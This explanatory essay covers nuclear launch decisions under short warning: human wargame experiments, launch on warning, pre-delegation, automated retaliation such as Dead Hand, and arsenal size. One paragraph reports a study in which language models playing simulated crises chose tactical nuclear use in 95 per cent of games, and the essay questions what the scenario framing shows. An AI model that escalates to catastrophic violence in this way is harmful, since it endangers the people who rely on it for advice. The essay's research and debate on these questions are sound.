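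People seem less restrained when they think missiles are already on the way. In a virtual-reality experiment by Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt, described by Princeton SGS, students and Washington policy professionals played an American president with about 15 minutes to respond to an apparent attack. Kütt said in *’15 minutes to save the world’*, a Guardian article reprinted by ISPR, that most participants picked an escalatory option and very few chose not to respond.

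The options people were given may explain part of this. In a later survey by Weiner, more people chose not to launch when that was explicitly listed as an option, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Adding that option to every leader's briefing would take almost no effort. NTI's *Risky Business* reports a proposal to make leaders consult their cabinet and military advisers before any nuclear decision that isn't urgent, but this would not help a leader who had only minutes to decide.

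Simulations with language models are poor evidence about people. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) discusses *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London in which three leading models played 21 simulated crises. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of them. But one scenario stated that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". This sets q at nearly 100 per cent, so a decision to strike in that scenario reveals little about how a model would assess an ambiguous warning.

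There is no comparable evidence on real leaders. No government has used nuclear weapons for fear of losing them, and none has published records of its leaders rehearsing such a decision with modern AI. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) recommends experimental wargames partly because the relevant software is classified. The nearest historical case is that of Stanislav Petrov, an officer rather than a leader, who was on duty at a Soviet warning centre in 1983 when a computer reported an American attack. He decided that the report was false and did not pass it on.

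### Four ways to prepare for an attack

A government that fears losing its nuclear weapons to an attack can try to fire them before they are destroyed, arrange for other people or an automated system to fire them, or build more.

| Response | Warning it needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Long enough to detect, decide and fire | A false alarm starts a war |
| Pre-delegation | None | An officer fires by mistake or without good reason |
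| Automated retaliation | None | A malfunction or hacker starts a war |
| Larger arsenal | None, if it is already dispersed | An arms race; more weapons to guard |

Launch on warning means firing after detecting an incoming attack but before it lands. It suits a country with reliable sensors, missiles ready to fire and a distant enemy. Intercontinental missiles take about 30 minutes to arrive, according to IFSH, a German peace research institute. Missiles from India could reach Pakistan's nearest garrisons in about three minutes, and South Korean missiles could hit many North Korean launchers in about six. Britain and France have more time, but a submarine at sea doesn't need to fire before missiles land on its home country.

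Having less time to decide also makes false alarms more dangerous. Suppose a warning system produces a serious false alarm every five years and officers correctly dismiss 99 per cent of them. The chance of a mistaken launch over 20 years is about 4 per cent. If officers have so little time that they dismiss only 90 per cent, the chance rises to 34 per cent. SIPRI notes that countries which store warheads separately take longer to launch, which reduces the risk of acting on a mistake. But separate storage also makes the depot a better target, so a country can't easily guard against both mistaken launch and attack.

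Pre-delegation works even if an attack comes without warning and kills the leadership. It can also deter an opponent who hopes to win by killing the leader, which seems to be part of the purpose of North Korea's 2022 law. The risk depends on who gets the authority and when, and is greatest with short-range weapons near a battlefield, like Pakistan's. A safer version would give authority to a few senior officers in protected places, require two of them to agree, and take effect only after a confirmed nuclear explosion. But it would not save a force from a conventional disarming strike.

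Automated retaliation would remove even those officers. The Soviet Union came close with a system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter. Once activated, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to check for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it found them and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker, so a person still made the final decision.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) warn that a country might automate retaliation because it fears losing its leaders, because it fears losing a conventional war too quickly to respond, or because it wants to make its threats more convincing. In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), they tested whether automation makes threats more convincing, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens nuclear use if NATO intervenes. Some people read that President Putin would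 decide whether to fire, and others read that a computer would.

| Sample | Belief that Russia would fire | Willingness to back down |
|---|---|---|
| 800 British citizens, 2023 | About 12 points higher with automation | Higher with automation |
| About 1,060 British citizens, 2024 | Higher with automation | No statistically significant difference |
| 117 British MPs, 2024 | About 39% in both cases | About 9 points higher with automation |

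The MPs are the closest any of these studies came to real decision-makers, but they were answering a survey, and each saw both versions. Every respondent read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat, whereas a real government would struggle to prove that its system existed without exposing it to hackers. The study also tested threats made during an invasion, so it can't show whether automation would deter an attack on a small nuclear force.

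Automated launch looks especially unsuitable for Pakistan and North Korea. An attack on their forces might well begin with conventional missiles, which radiation sensors would not detect. A system that fired whenever it lost contact with the capital would respond to such an attack, but it might also fire because of jamming or a power cut. In the May 2025 conflict, Indian missiles struck close to Pakistan's nuclear sites, although India was probably not trying to disarm Pakistan. A person might have waited to learn India's intent, while an automated system would have followed its preset rule. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest a treaty against automated launch but accept that it may be impossible to verify.

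Larger arsenals avoid these problems if the extra weapons have their own hiding places. Schelling pointed out that fear of surprise attack can reverse the usual argument for smaller arsenals. Suppose a country wants ten missiles to survive, and each attacking missile has a 50 per cent chance of destroying one. The attacker needs 20 missiles to reduce a force of 20 to ten, 80 to reduce a force of 40 to ten, and 240 if the force is 80. But this assumes that the attacker aims at missiles one at a time. A breakthrough that revealed every launcher would change the result, and a neighbour might see the build-up as preparation for a first strike.

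The safest of these responses for states with only minutes of warning is a force that can survive without a decision in that time. In extracts reprinted by Isegoria, Schelling argued that the owner of such a force can wait and check an ambiguous warning, and that an opponent who knows this has less reason to fear a hasty launch. Such a force takes years to build, so a government that lacks one when a crisis begins may turn to pre-delegation, which requires only an order.
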